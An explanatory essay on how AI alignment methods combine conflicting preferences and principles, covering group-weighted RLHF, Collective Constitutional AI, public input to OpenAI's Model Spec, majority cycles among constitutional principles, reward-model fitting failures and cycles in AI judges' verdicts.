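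Extra groups can also distort the result. Suppose the clustering finds a fourth group, 1% of the population, whose members give 1 point to C and 0 to the other responses. The worst-off rule ignores group size, so it raises C from 33% to 67% and drops B altogether. If that 1% consists of careless annotators, their mistakes decide most of the outcome, whereas they would hardly change the weighted sum.

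Small groups also need enough data for a reliable reward model. *Who Should We Listen to More?* applies a welfare objective to data collection, choosing whose feedback to collect next based on how well the existing data serve each type of person. Its guarantee covers only the optimisation of the estimated benefits, so errors in the estimates can still direct the labelling budget to the wrong people.

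### Answers in proportion to the groups

Proportional methods don't need scores, because they aim only to give each group's favourite response in proportion to the group's share of the population. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, do this without labelled groups. If 60% of people prefer C to A, at most 40% can have A as their favourite. A response's weakest pairwise result is therefore an upper limit on the share of people who rank it first, and the method gives each response a probability proportional to that limit.

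In the medical example the limits are 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C, which add up to 100%, so the method recovers the group shares exactly. It is less accurate when the limits add up to more than 100%. Adding the compromise response E, which nobody ranks first but which has a limit of 45%, raises the total to 145%. The model would then give E 31% of the time, and each group's favourite would get only 69% of its proportional share.

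No method that uses only pairwise votes can avoid such errors, because different sets of rankings can produce the same votes. If half of the people rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A, every pair splits 50–50 and B is nobody's favourite. If all six rankings are equally common, every pair also splits 50–50, but B is the favourite of a third of the people.

Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee groups a positive fraction of their share and always choose a Condorcet winner. They therefore add a setting that gradually moves the policy towards the response with the highest limit, which is the minimax choice. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's choice beat a random film 77.8% of the time but gave no probability to at least one group's favourite. The proportional method beat a random film 59.9% of the time and gave every group's favourite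 at least 49% of its share. With the setting at the minimax end, the method's results matched RLHF's.

The results were weaker on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba. With ten colours and 1,000 simulated people, the most proportional setting gave the worst-served group's favourite only 9% of its share, compared with none under direct preference optimisation. On general instructions, the figure rose from 38% to 50% when the groups differed in preferred style, but from 13% to 14% when they differed in expertise. Kim and colleagues attribute this to noise from GPT-4.1, which classified the responses, and call their results initial evidence.

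Xiao and colleagues set a similar target, which they call group preference matching. The developer divides people into subgroups whose preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model, finds the mix that matches each subgroup, and averages the mixes, weighted by subgroup size. In the medical example, this again gives the group shares. They prove that ordinary RLHF does not always reach this target, but report no experiments on it.

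They also claim that every valid division gives the same answer, so it would not matter where the group boundaries are drawn. This holds if each subgroup's full rankings follow the Luce model, because the answer is then the share of people who rank each response first. The claim fails if only the pairwise votes have to fit the model. When half the population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks C over B over A, equal scores fit the pooled votes perfectly and give each response 33%. Treating the halves as separate groups gives A 50%, C 50% and B 0%.

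### Separate models for each group

Instead of using a single signal, the developer can train a model for each group, or train one model that users can steer with their stated preferences. In the medical example, everyone could then receive their first choice and score 2, which no single policy achieves for more than one group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts personalisation among the methods that make the aggregation rule more explicit, but warns that some of this work has not yet moved from preprints into settled practice.

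The system has to know which group a user belongs to, though a rough guess can be enough. With the 2, 1, 0 scoring, if wrong guesses are split evenly between the other two groups, a system that identifies the group more than 40% of the time has a higher average score than one that always gives B. Even when the average is higher, a patient from group 1 whom the system mistakes for a member of group 3 gets his last choice.

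Shirali and colleagues say a developer might keep a single policy because it cannot observe the user's type, or because a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Both reasons could apply to the blood test, the second because a man's preference for direct advice does not change the evidence on whether screening helps him.

Personalisation also does not work when one person's answer affects others. If a health service prints one leaflet for every patient, the groups have to share it. If a chatbot refers patients for tests at clinics with limited appointments, those patients lengthen the wait for everyone else. If a user asks for help that could harm a third party, the person at risk also has a stake in the answer. Giving each group its own model in these cases lets the person asking decide for everyone affected, so the developer still needs a rule for combining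 the groups' preferences.

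## Choosing constitutional principles by public vote

Developers who use a written constitution have to combine conflicting views at two stages. People disagree about which principles to include, and the chosen principles can then conflict over a particular response. The company usually chooses the principles. *Constitutional AI* and most work that followed it take the list as given, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that in practice this may mean a company board decides. The alternative is to put the text to a public vote.

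### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran a public vote on constitutional principles in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process and the resulting model.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults, roughly representative of the United States by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without that requirement had attracted too much spam. They used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense,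 offensive statements and demands that a constitution cannot meet, such as requiring the AI to report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

Polis looks for groups of people who vote alike. It treats each participant's votes as a list of numbers and uses principal components analysis to reduce the list to two coordinates, keeping as much of the variation as possible. It then sorts the points into clusters. It found two groups, which the paper puts at 708 and 386 people, although these add up to more than the 1,002 participants.

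Each statement s then gets a group-aware consensus score, the product over the groups g of the estimated chance that a member agrees:

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s).

If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. A statement that 80% of each group agrees with scores 0.64, although both statements have about 80% support overall. Multiplying the two rates penalizes a statement that one group dislikes and gives both groups equal weight despite their different sizes. A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree".

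The researchers chose a cut-off of 0.723 to give the public constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own, which had 95. A statement passes if just over 85% of each group agrees, or if one group is unanimous and at least 72.3% of the other agrees. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the model, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced 75 principles.

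*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, since the chosen principles govern the model even when it serves people who rejected them. That is true, but the bar was far higher than a majority, and 107 members of the smaller group, about a tenth of all participants, could have blocked a statement that everyone else supported. A bigger problem is that the agreement a statement needs depends on how many groups the software finds. With three groups, a statement that 85% of each group supported would score only 0.61 and fail.

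Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the constitution's text by training one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's published list of principles for Claude, keeping everything else the same.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
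| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The Elo ratings come from people who compared the models' answers. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the one visible difference in the table is small. The public model showed less social bias than the baseline on all nine dimensions of a standard test, but it reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well across the whole spectrum, by two to three points. The researchers attributed this to the model declining to give opinions more often. Some answers followed the constitution closely. For example, the public model declined to write a very scary story about death, and its constitution contained a principle favouring the least scary response. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles, so the experiment is better evidence that the process can be carried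 out than that the model does what the public voted for.

### The statements that failed

The statements left out for lack of agreement between the groups included two that contradict each other. One was that the AI should put "the collective or common good over individual preferences or rights", and the other was that it should put "personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare". Both were among the researchers' own 21 seed statements, so the researchers had set out to test this disagreement.

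Dropping the pair did not remove the conflict. One principle in the public constitution favors the response that most encourages the common good, and another favors the one that most respects human autonomy. Each value passed on its own, but the statements ranking one above the other failed, and a model needs such a ranking when the two conflict.

The blood-test question shows the same gap. Anthropic's constitution has a principle against giving medical advice, which favours response C, the referral to a doctor. The public constitution has no counterpart, although a seed statement proposed one. Its principle on clear and concise answers favours A, the recommendation, while its principle on balanced information reflecting all sides favours B. Its principle on encouraging users to look at other sources arguably favours C.

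### Why approval cannot cycle but can contradict

Voting on statements one at a time cannot produce a Condorcet cycle among them, because each statement gets its own score and voters never compare one with another. However, the procedure doesn't check whether the approved statements are consistent with one another.

In an example with three voters, p is the claim "men like this patient should have the test" and q is the claim "a chatbot should give advice about medical tests". A third statement, "p and q", affirms both.

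| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Voter 2 thinks the test is worthwhile but wants doctors to advise on it. Voter 3 trusts the chatbot but thinks the test does more harm than good. Every voter is consistent, yet the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects the two together. This is the discursive dilemma, a problem in judgment aggregation, which studies how to combine people's verdicts on connected statements instead of their rankings of options. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual verdicts, treat all voters alike, treat all statements alike, and always return a complete and consistent collective verdict.

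A constitution lists only what people approved, so it does not show the dilemma. It would contain p and q, and a model that followed both would recommend the test, which two of the three voters oppose.

Majority cycles are one case of inconsistent judgments. Suppose people vote yes or no on three statements: recommending the test is better than explaining the options, explaining is better than referring, and referring is better than recommending. In the medical population, the statements get 65%, 75% and 60% yes votes. A simple majority rule would put all three into the constitution, and no model could follow all three at once.

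If participants are consistent and the estimated shares are right, the consensus score prevents any set of six or fewer approved statements from being contradictory. For any statement that scores at least 0.723, the shares of the two groups who don't agree add up to at most 30 percentage points, a maximum reached when 85% of each group agrees. If a set of statements were contradictory, every consistent participant would fail to agree with at least one of them, so these shares would have to total at least 200 points across the set, 100 for each group. That would take at least seven statements. The estimated shares are only roughly right, because each participant voted on only a fraction of the statements.

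This is a real achievement, but a narrow one. It comes from the high threshold rather than anything specific to Polis. Principles such as "Be clear and concise" and "reflect all sides" do not contradict each other, and most people will approve both.

### What the consensus filter leaves open

The filter keeps the constitution stable by leaving out contested principles, so no large part of either group wants to strike out any single principle. But users will still ask about contested matters, and the model has to respond. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included principles independently of one another and left the trade-offs to the model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* frames the problem as deciding whose principles count, which conflicts matter and how to break ties.

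They read the votes as a sign of common ground, which is fair for the statements themselves. Their polarisation index, which is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when equal numbers agree and disagree, had a median of 0.25. However, they acknowledge that people who agree on an abstract rule may still disagree about how to apply it. A vote on abstract rules can't detect that disagreement.

Broad support for each principle does not guarantee broad support for the whole document either. If seven principles each have 85% support in both groups, it is possible that nobody accepts all seven, and the public constitution has 75. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) gives some evidence that people judge a whole constitution differently from its parts. Participants who compared constitutions generated by two methods had little preference between them when shown single principles, but preferred one on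 every dimension when shown the complete documents. Factuality mattered most to their choice between whole documents, yet as a single principle it rated much like the others. The paper recommends that developers check a finished constitution with the people it is meant to represent before training on it. Voting on each statement separately does not provide that check.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* criticises Collective Constitutional AI for offering no formal guarantees, and suggests treating the choice of a constitution as a multi-winner election, like the election of a committee. The candidates are values, and the winners form the text. Some rules for such elections give a group with 35% of voters roughly 35% of the seats. The smaller Polis group would then gain principles of its own instead of only a veto. But a proportional text would probably include both the collective-good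 statement and the liberty statement, since each has its supporters. The constitution would be more representative but contain more contradictions, and it is unclear whether a model would handle them well.

### Ranking whole texts

People can instead vote on complete texts, in which the author has already made the trade-offs. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system at Google DeepMind that does this for small groups. They call it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About five people privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Then:

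1. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements of the group's view.
2. A second model predicts, from each person's written opinion, how that person would rank the 16.
3. The Schulze method, which compares chains of majorities, combines the predicted rankings and returns a winner. The system repeats this to produce several statements.
4. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same method picks the one they go on to criticise.
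5. The system drafts revised statements in the light of the criticisms, and the group ranks again.

The system uses rankings instead of the welfare functions used in an earlier version. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* defends this change by arguing that welfare functions may reward people who exaggerate how strongly they feel.

Ranking whole texts brings Condorcet cycles back, because people now compare three or more options. The Schulze method can still pick a winner, as it picked A in the medical example, but it works less well for five people. Arora, Eppstein and Huynh note in *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* that the method has a unique winner when all the margins differ, and otherwise needs a tie-break. In a three-way cycle among five people, the margins can't all differ. Each person's ranking supports at most two of the three links, so the links share at most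 ten votes, and each needs at least three. The votes must therefore split 3, 3, 3 or 4, 3, 3. Suppose four people prefer text X to Y, three prefer Y to Z, and three prefer Z to X. X eliminates Y, but the strongest paths from X to Z and from Z to X both have three votes. A tie-break then picks between X and Z, even though three of the five people prefer Z to X.

Participants still preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, though the mediators were trained participants, not professionals. They preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. The initial statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, about the minority's share of the group, and the revised statements gave them 36%.

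Participants changed their minds, and this is the finding most relevant to cycles. The gap between the shares on the two sides of an issue widened by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants who only read one another's opinions did not converge. If deliberation also brought people's rankings closer together, it could remove a cycle, which no voting rule can do. But Tessler and colleagues measured agreement with a single position, not rankings of three or more, so their results don't show that this happens.

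A group of five is also much smaller than a national public. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that seeking endorsement from very large groups may yield short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process among the tables. This keeps each step small enough to check, but the final text can lack majority support. If each level chose between two texts by simple majority, a text could win with 216 supporters out of 1,000, with six of the ten people backing it at each of six tables in each of six clusters of ten tables.

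### Public input to OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision in February 2025. Around that time, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gave a fuller account in August.

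About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably differ, ranked four responses to each, and gave reasons. They did not vote on the text of the Model Spec. A reasoning model then applied the Spec to rank the same responses. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

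If the 80% counts pairs of responses, it can be compared with the medical example, where the best possible single ranking of A, B and C agrees with people on only 60% of pairs. People were therefore probably less divided than that on most of OpenAI's prompts, although the 80% is an average and a few prompts may have divided them as badly. The reasoning model may also misread the Spec, and OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influences how it interprets the text.

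OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted amendments and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the feedback and drafted amendments, and a model checked them against the participants' written reasons. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Because no voting rule decides the outcome, the process cannot produce a majority cycle, but the company is also not bound by the result. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they supported the final wording.

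Like Collective Constitutional AI, the exercise dealt with preferences that most participants shared. OpenAI lists disagreement among participants as a subject for future research, and accepts that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone. Every participant ranked four responses per prompt, so if enough people ranked the same prompts, researchers could look for majority cycles in the published rankings.

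OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a continuing investment. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries building their own models revise the constitution step by step with public participation, but warns that a constitution that is too fluid loses its function. Majority cycles could cause this instability. If A, B and C were rival constitutions and the public ranked them as the medical groups rank the responses, simple majorities could keep replacing one with another indefinitely, even if nobody changed their mind. Requiring a two-thirds majority for any amendment would end the cycle. B would still replace C, with 75% support, but A and B would each survive once adopted, so the starting constitution would determine which one governed the model.

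## Applying conflicting principles to pairs of responses

After developers settle on a constitution, a model uses it to compare responses two at a time. The principles often favour different responses, so each comparison needs a way to combine the principles. If each principle counts as a voter, a single constitution can produce a majority cycle, even if everyone accepts all of it.

### A cycle among three principles

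Anthropic has asked annotators to judge responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The table applies these principles to the medical example. The weights equal the earlier group shares, so the numbers stay the same.

| Principle | Weight | Order | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 40% | A, B, C | A answers the question, B informs him and C only refers him |
| Honesty | 35% | B, C, A | B gives both sides, C claims nothing doubtful and A presents a disputed question as settled |
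| Harmlessness | 25% | C, A, B | C sends him to a doctor, A at least sends him to a clinic and B leaves him alone with statistics |

A beats B on helpfulness and harmlessness, B beats C on helpfulness and honesty, and C beats A on honesty and harmlessness. Each comparison is decided by two principles to one, and the three results form a cycle. When the principles are weighted, the majorities are again 65%, 75% and 60%.

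A developer can measure how many users belong to a group, but has to choose how much weight to give a principle such as honesty. As with groups, the cycle disappears only if one principle gets at least half of the total weight.

### How often criteria form cycles

Benchmarks provide the best evidence that criteria can form cycles, because several metrics rank the same set of models. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied the results of 23 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. On formal logic, three of the models had these results:

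| Model | Accuracy | Time | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

If faster and shorter answers count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every set of three of the six metrics and every set of three of the 22 models, about 30,800 combinations per subject. If the metrics ranked the models at random, about one combination in 18 would be a cycle, so it is more surprising that six subjects had none than that 51 had at least one.

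A broader test gives a better idea of the frequency. Gordienko and colleagues tried 83 sets of models and 42 sets of accuracy and efficiency metrics on every subject, and the majorities gave a consistent order in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. With three metrics, the result depended on what they measured:

| Metrics | Consistent majority order |
|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 100% |
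| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.9% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.8% |

When the metrics were accuracy, time and length, no model beat all the others in 16% of cases. The metrics can favour different models without forming a cycle. On questions about human ageing, one model was the most accurate, another the fastest and a third the briefest. The briefest model still beat each of the others on two of the three metrics.

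These results apply only partly to principles. They suggest that principles with nearly the same meaning, such as politeness and respect, will rarely form a cycle, and that cycles are more likely when following one principle means sacrificing another. But the 16% figure is not an estimate for constitutions, because the metrics ranked whole models by measured averages, whereas principles rank individual responses according to a model's reading of a text. More accurate models are also often slower, but it is unclear how often more honest responses are less helpful.

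### Five ways to combine principles

| Method | Result in the medical example | Can a cycle survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one principle at random for each comparison | A beats B in 65% of draws, B beats C in 75%, C beats A in 60% | Yes |
| Take the majority of principles | The same cycle every time | Yes |
| Put the principles in strict priority order | A, if helpfulness comes first | No, if each principle gives a consistent order |
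| Add up weighted scores | B, with 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place | No |
| Let one judge read the whole text | Depends on the judge | Yes |

When principles are drawn at random, the constitution behaves like the population in the medical example. Drawing one principle per pair produces cyclic labels about a third of the time. Many draws per pair reproduce the three majorities, so a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons per pair again puts B first. A developer can avoid cyclic labels by drawing one principle per prompt and using it for all the responses to that prompt. The labels for each prompt then follow a consistent order, but that order varies between prompts.

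Majority voting among the principles produces the same cycle every time, so collecting more labels does not help. Gordienko and colleagues suggest that when no option beats all the others, the developer should find the Smith set and pick the member that does best on the criterion that matters most for the application. In the medical example, the developer would pick whichever of A, B and C does best on the most important principle.

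A strict priority order compares two responses on the first principle and moves to the next one only if they tie. Like alphabetical order, it never produces a cycle. In the medical example, no two responses tie on any principle, so the first principle decides everything. The result is A if helpfulness comes first, B if honesty does and C if harmlessness does. A tiny advantage on the first principle also outweighs any disadvantage on the others.

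Developers might soften a strict priority order among principles by ignoring small differences, but that can bring the cycle back. Suppose three responses score 6, 5 and 4 for harmlessness, the rule ignores gaps of one point, and honesty, the next principle, ranks the responses in the opposite order. The response with 6 beats the one with 4 on harmlessness. Honesty decides the other two pairs, so 4 beats 5 and 5 beats 6. A cycle can also form if a judge may answer "not applicable" for some pairs.

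Weighted scores cannot form a cycle if the judge scores each response separately, but the winner depends on the weights and the points, as it did with group scores. Developers can estimate the weights from human choices. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, did this for long answers to questions, using nine criteria and about 5,000 sampled human comparisons. The fitted weights predicted people's choices about as well as leading AI judges did. Coherence and completeness had the largest positive weights, but relevance and grammar had negative ones, so the score ranks the more relevant of two otherwise equal answers lower. Jahan and colleagues suggest that paired answers may hardly have differed in relevance and grammar, in which case the negative weights mean little.

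A judge that reads the whole constitution has no fixed rule for combining the principles. It may give most weight to directness when it compares A with B and to honesty when it compares A with C, which can produce a cycle. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Inverse Constitutional AI* that a constitution "may be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete", which leaves the judge room for interpretation. Asking the judge to rank all the responses at once prevents a cycle within that ranking, but the order of A and B may then depend on which other responses are included.

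### How much the method matters in practice

Findeis and colleagues reverse the constitutional method by having a model propose principles that might explain existing human choices, then check how many of those choices the principles reproduce. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to compare ways of combining the same principles. For each pair of responses, a model recorded whether each principle favoured the first, favoured the second or did not apply. They then combined these votes by majority or by priority, starting with the principle that had best matched the human choices. They also gave a model the full list of principles and asked it to judge each pair.

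The table gives the average agreement across three datasets and six models. The refined principles come from a procedure that drops weak principles and rewrites marginal ones using examples they get right and wrong.

| Methods compared | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and majority | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Judge and priority order | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Majority and priority order | 83.4% | 85.7% |

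Two methods that chose at random would agree on half of the pairs. The last row is the best measure of the rule's effect, because majority and priority use the same recorded votes. With the original principles, they disagree on about one pair in six. The other rows also reflect the judge's inconsistency. When the same model applied the same principle twice and found it relevant both times, it favoured the same response 80.5% of the time. Two different models agreed 72% to 73% of the time.

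No method reproduced the human choices well. With the original principles, the judge matched 64.5% of them, the majority 60.7% and the priority order 60.1%. With the refined principles, the figures were 65.5%, 64.6% and 62.5%. Clifford and colleagues plausibly attribute the judge's early lead to its freedom to fill gaps in the principles with its own preferences. If so, part of the judge's accuracy comes from those preferences and not from the constitution.

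They also prove that a decision tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to reproduce a majority vote of d principles, but only 2d + 1 to reproduce a priority order. With 29 principles, a majority vote requires at least 16,384 leaves and a priority order requires 59. A developer who trains a small, readable tree on the votes will therefore tend to get something close to a priority order. Because the datasets contain only pairs of responses, the study shows how much a list of principles leaves undecided, but not how often the principles form cycles.

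### How a fitted reward can contradict every principle

After combining the principles, developers usually fit a reward model to the results. Even when the results contain no cycle, the fitted model can reverse a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues give an example, and Hollender and Kraiczy explain why this happens.

They use Ge and colleagues' linear model, with principles as the voters, and represent each principle and the reward as a direction in feature space. The further a response lies in a principle's direction, the better it follows that principle. With two features and two principles that point in different directions, any linear reward is a weighted sum of the two principles' scores.

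The table is a version of Ge and colleagues' example. Helpfulness has two-thirds of the votes and harmlessness one-third, and the comparisons include only X, Y and Z.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | −0.47 |
| Z | 0 | 2 | −0.94 |
| Z′ | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.17 |

The more helpful response wins every comparison, so X beats Y, Y beats Z and X beats Z, each with two-thirds of the votes. The votes are symmetrical around Y, so the best-fitting scores put Y halfway between X and Z. The gaps in helpfulness are 1 and 2, but the gaps in harmlessness are both 1, so the reward can put Y halfway only if it is a multiple of harmlessness alone. That multiple is negative because X has to come first. Helpfulness therefore gets a weight of zero, even though the more helpful response always won. Because the reward falls as harmlessness rises,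 Z′ scores lower than Z despite being better on both principles.

Adding Z′ to the comparisons may not help if it nearly copies Z, as in Ge and colleagues' three near-identical pairs. Two nearly identical responses get almost the same score whatever the weights, so the loss from comparing them is always close to log 2 and barely affects the fit. The comparisons between distant responses determine the weights.

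Disagreement between the principles is also part of the cause. If they agreed on every pair, the fit could keep raising the weights until even tiny differences counted. When they disagree, the fit penalizes a large gap between two scores because some votes go the other way, so the weights stay small. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a budget, most of which goes to common comparisons and to responses that are far apart. They also show that an explicit cap on the weights causes the same failure with only one principle.

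### Richer models and more even data

More flexible reward models can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of degree d by arranging the responses so that a simple weighted sum already gives them their best possible scores, and no other polynomial of that degree gives the same scores. They place d + 1 responses on each of d parallel lines and one more response off the lines. Any two polynomials of degree d that agree at all of these points must be identical. The extra flexibility therefore doesn't help, and the weighted sum ranks a near-copy on the wrong side, as in the example above.

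They use a similar argument for neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. The construction needs 27 responses for a hidden layer of two units, and more for wider layers. They suspect that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network used in language models, but have not proved it.

The theorem implies that every model of fixed size fails on some dataset, though a larger model may succeed on that dataset. If a model is large enough to score each response in the data independently, and annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count and respect unanimous preferences among them. The developer still cannot be sure that the model will succeed when the data change.

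Hollender and Kraiczy also change the data while keeping the weighted-sum reward. They assume that the differences between compared responses are spread evenly over all directions and have the same length. If at least two principles also point in different directions, the fitted reward never contradicts a unanimous preference, even between responses not in the data.

This is because, with such even data, each principle's loss depends only on the size of the reward direction and its angle to the principle. If the reward went against a change that every principle favours, tilting it towards that change without altering its size would reduce its angle to every principle and lower every loss, so the original reward could not have been the best fit. In the example, this rules out the negative weight on harmlessness.

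Developers can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy show that this step is necessary, because unequal lengths can bring the failure back even when the directions are evenly spread. Evenly spread directions are much harder to achieve, because real responses are unlikely to vary equally in every direction. Hollender and Kraiczy have also not yet worked out how many comparisons would be enough.

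Balanced data do not make the reward follow the majority, either, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If one principle has 51% of the votes and another has 49%, following every majority means ignoring the second principle completely, and a shift of two points would reverse which one is ignored. Balanced data also cannot resolve the medical cycle, because the principles disagree on every pair of A, B and C.

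### Cycles that come from the judge

An AI judge can also produce a cycle by mistake, even when it applies only one principle. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare every pair of eight summaries for each of 30 documents, one criterion at a time. On coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of the sets of three summaries formed a cycle, depending on the model. But across the criteria, 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one cycle.

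These figures are consistent because eight summaries make 56 sets of three, so if half of the documents have a single cycle each, the overall rate is only 0.9%. The cycles were concentrated in a few documents. On the worst one, the model Mistral-Small-3.1 produced cycles in 17 of the 56 sets. Coin flips would produce 14 on average, and the maximum possible is 20.

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often recent models produce a cycle when they compare four responses to the same prompt. The rate was between 5% and 9%, compared with 62.5% for coin flips. A lower rate does not necessarily mean a better judge, because a judge that often declares a tie has fewer chances to contradict itself. One change of wording reduced the cycle rate from 6.7% to 2.3% but also reduced the judge's accuracy from 85.7% to 76.8%.

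### Removing cycles as noise

Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat cycles as random errors and remove them during training. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards, works as follows:

1. The judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt.
2. A fast algorithm looks for an order of the responses that contradicts as few of the verdicts as possible. It goes mainly by each response's wins minus its losses.
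3. The method deletes the verdicts that contradict this order.
4. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining verdicts.

The method assumes that the responses have one true ranking and that each verdict is independently correct with the same probability, above one half, so a wrong verdict between responses far apart in the ranking tends to appear in many cycles. For example, if a judge with 90% accuracy compares five responses and wrongly prefers the worst to the best, that verdict forms about 2.4 cycles on average with the three responses in between. A wrong verdict between neighbours in the ranking creates no cycle unless there are other errors, so the method cannot detect it. The method also misses consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers.

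Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts, using verdicts from a larger Qwen model. They tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts on which another AI model judges the answers.

| Source of the reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 |
| Win rate, with cycles left in | 51.6 |
| Win rate, after deleting verdicts at random | 51.6 |
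| HodgeRank | 52.5 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 |

Each score is an average over five runs. Individual runs varied by about one point, so the lead over the plain win rate is modest and the lead over HodgeRank could easily be chance. Gupta and Kumar removed cycles in a similar way and found no consistent improvement in agreement with human rankings. Agreement was higher than with the win rate for one judge, lower for another and the same for two, and each change amounted to one swapped pair of systems.

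In the medical cycle, each response has one win and one loss, so the algorithm breaks the tie arbitrarily. If it puts A first, it deletes the verdict for C over A and gives A a reward of 1, B a reward of 0 and C a reward of −1. If it puts B first, B gets the reward of 1 instead. The training signal then has a clear winner and a clear loser, which the method's assumptions do not justify, since the three principles do not favour any response overall.

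### Several consistent orders in one model

Some cycles in a single judge's verdicts may not be random errors either. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks were factual, such as judging which of two cities has more people. The other two were to judge which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The researchers repeated each comparison many times, with different wordings and in both orders.

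If a model chose between items using a single score for each item plus independent random noise, then whenever it picked i over j and j over k at least half of the time, it would pick i over k at least as often as it made either of the other two choices. Chawla and colleagues found more and larger violations of this rule than random noise would explain in nearly all combinations of model and task, including when they kept the wording and order of the items fixed. Some of the violations were cycles. In the car task, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, preferred sacrificing a male athlete to sacrificing a male executive, the executive to an old woman, and the old woman to the athlete.

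Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of several consistent orders, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. The effective number of orders ranged from 1 to about 4.9. In the car task it was 1 for Gemma 4 31B, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.6 for human participants. They suggest that training on text and feedback from people with conflicting values leaves several perspectives in one language model.

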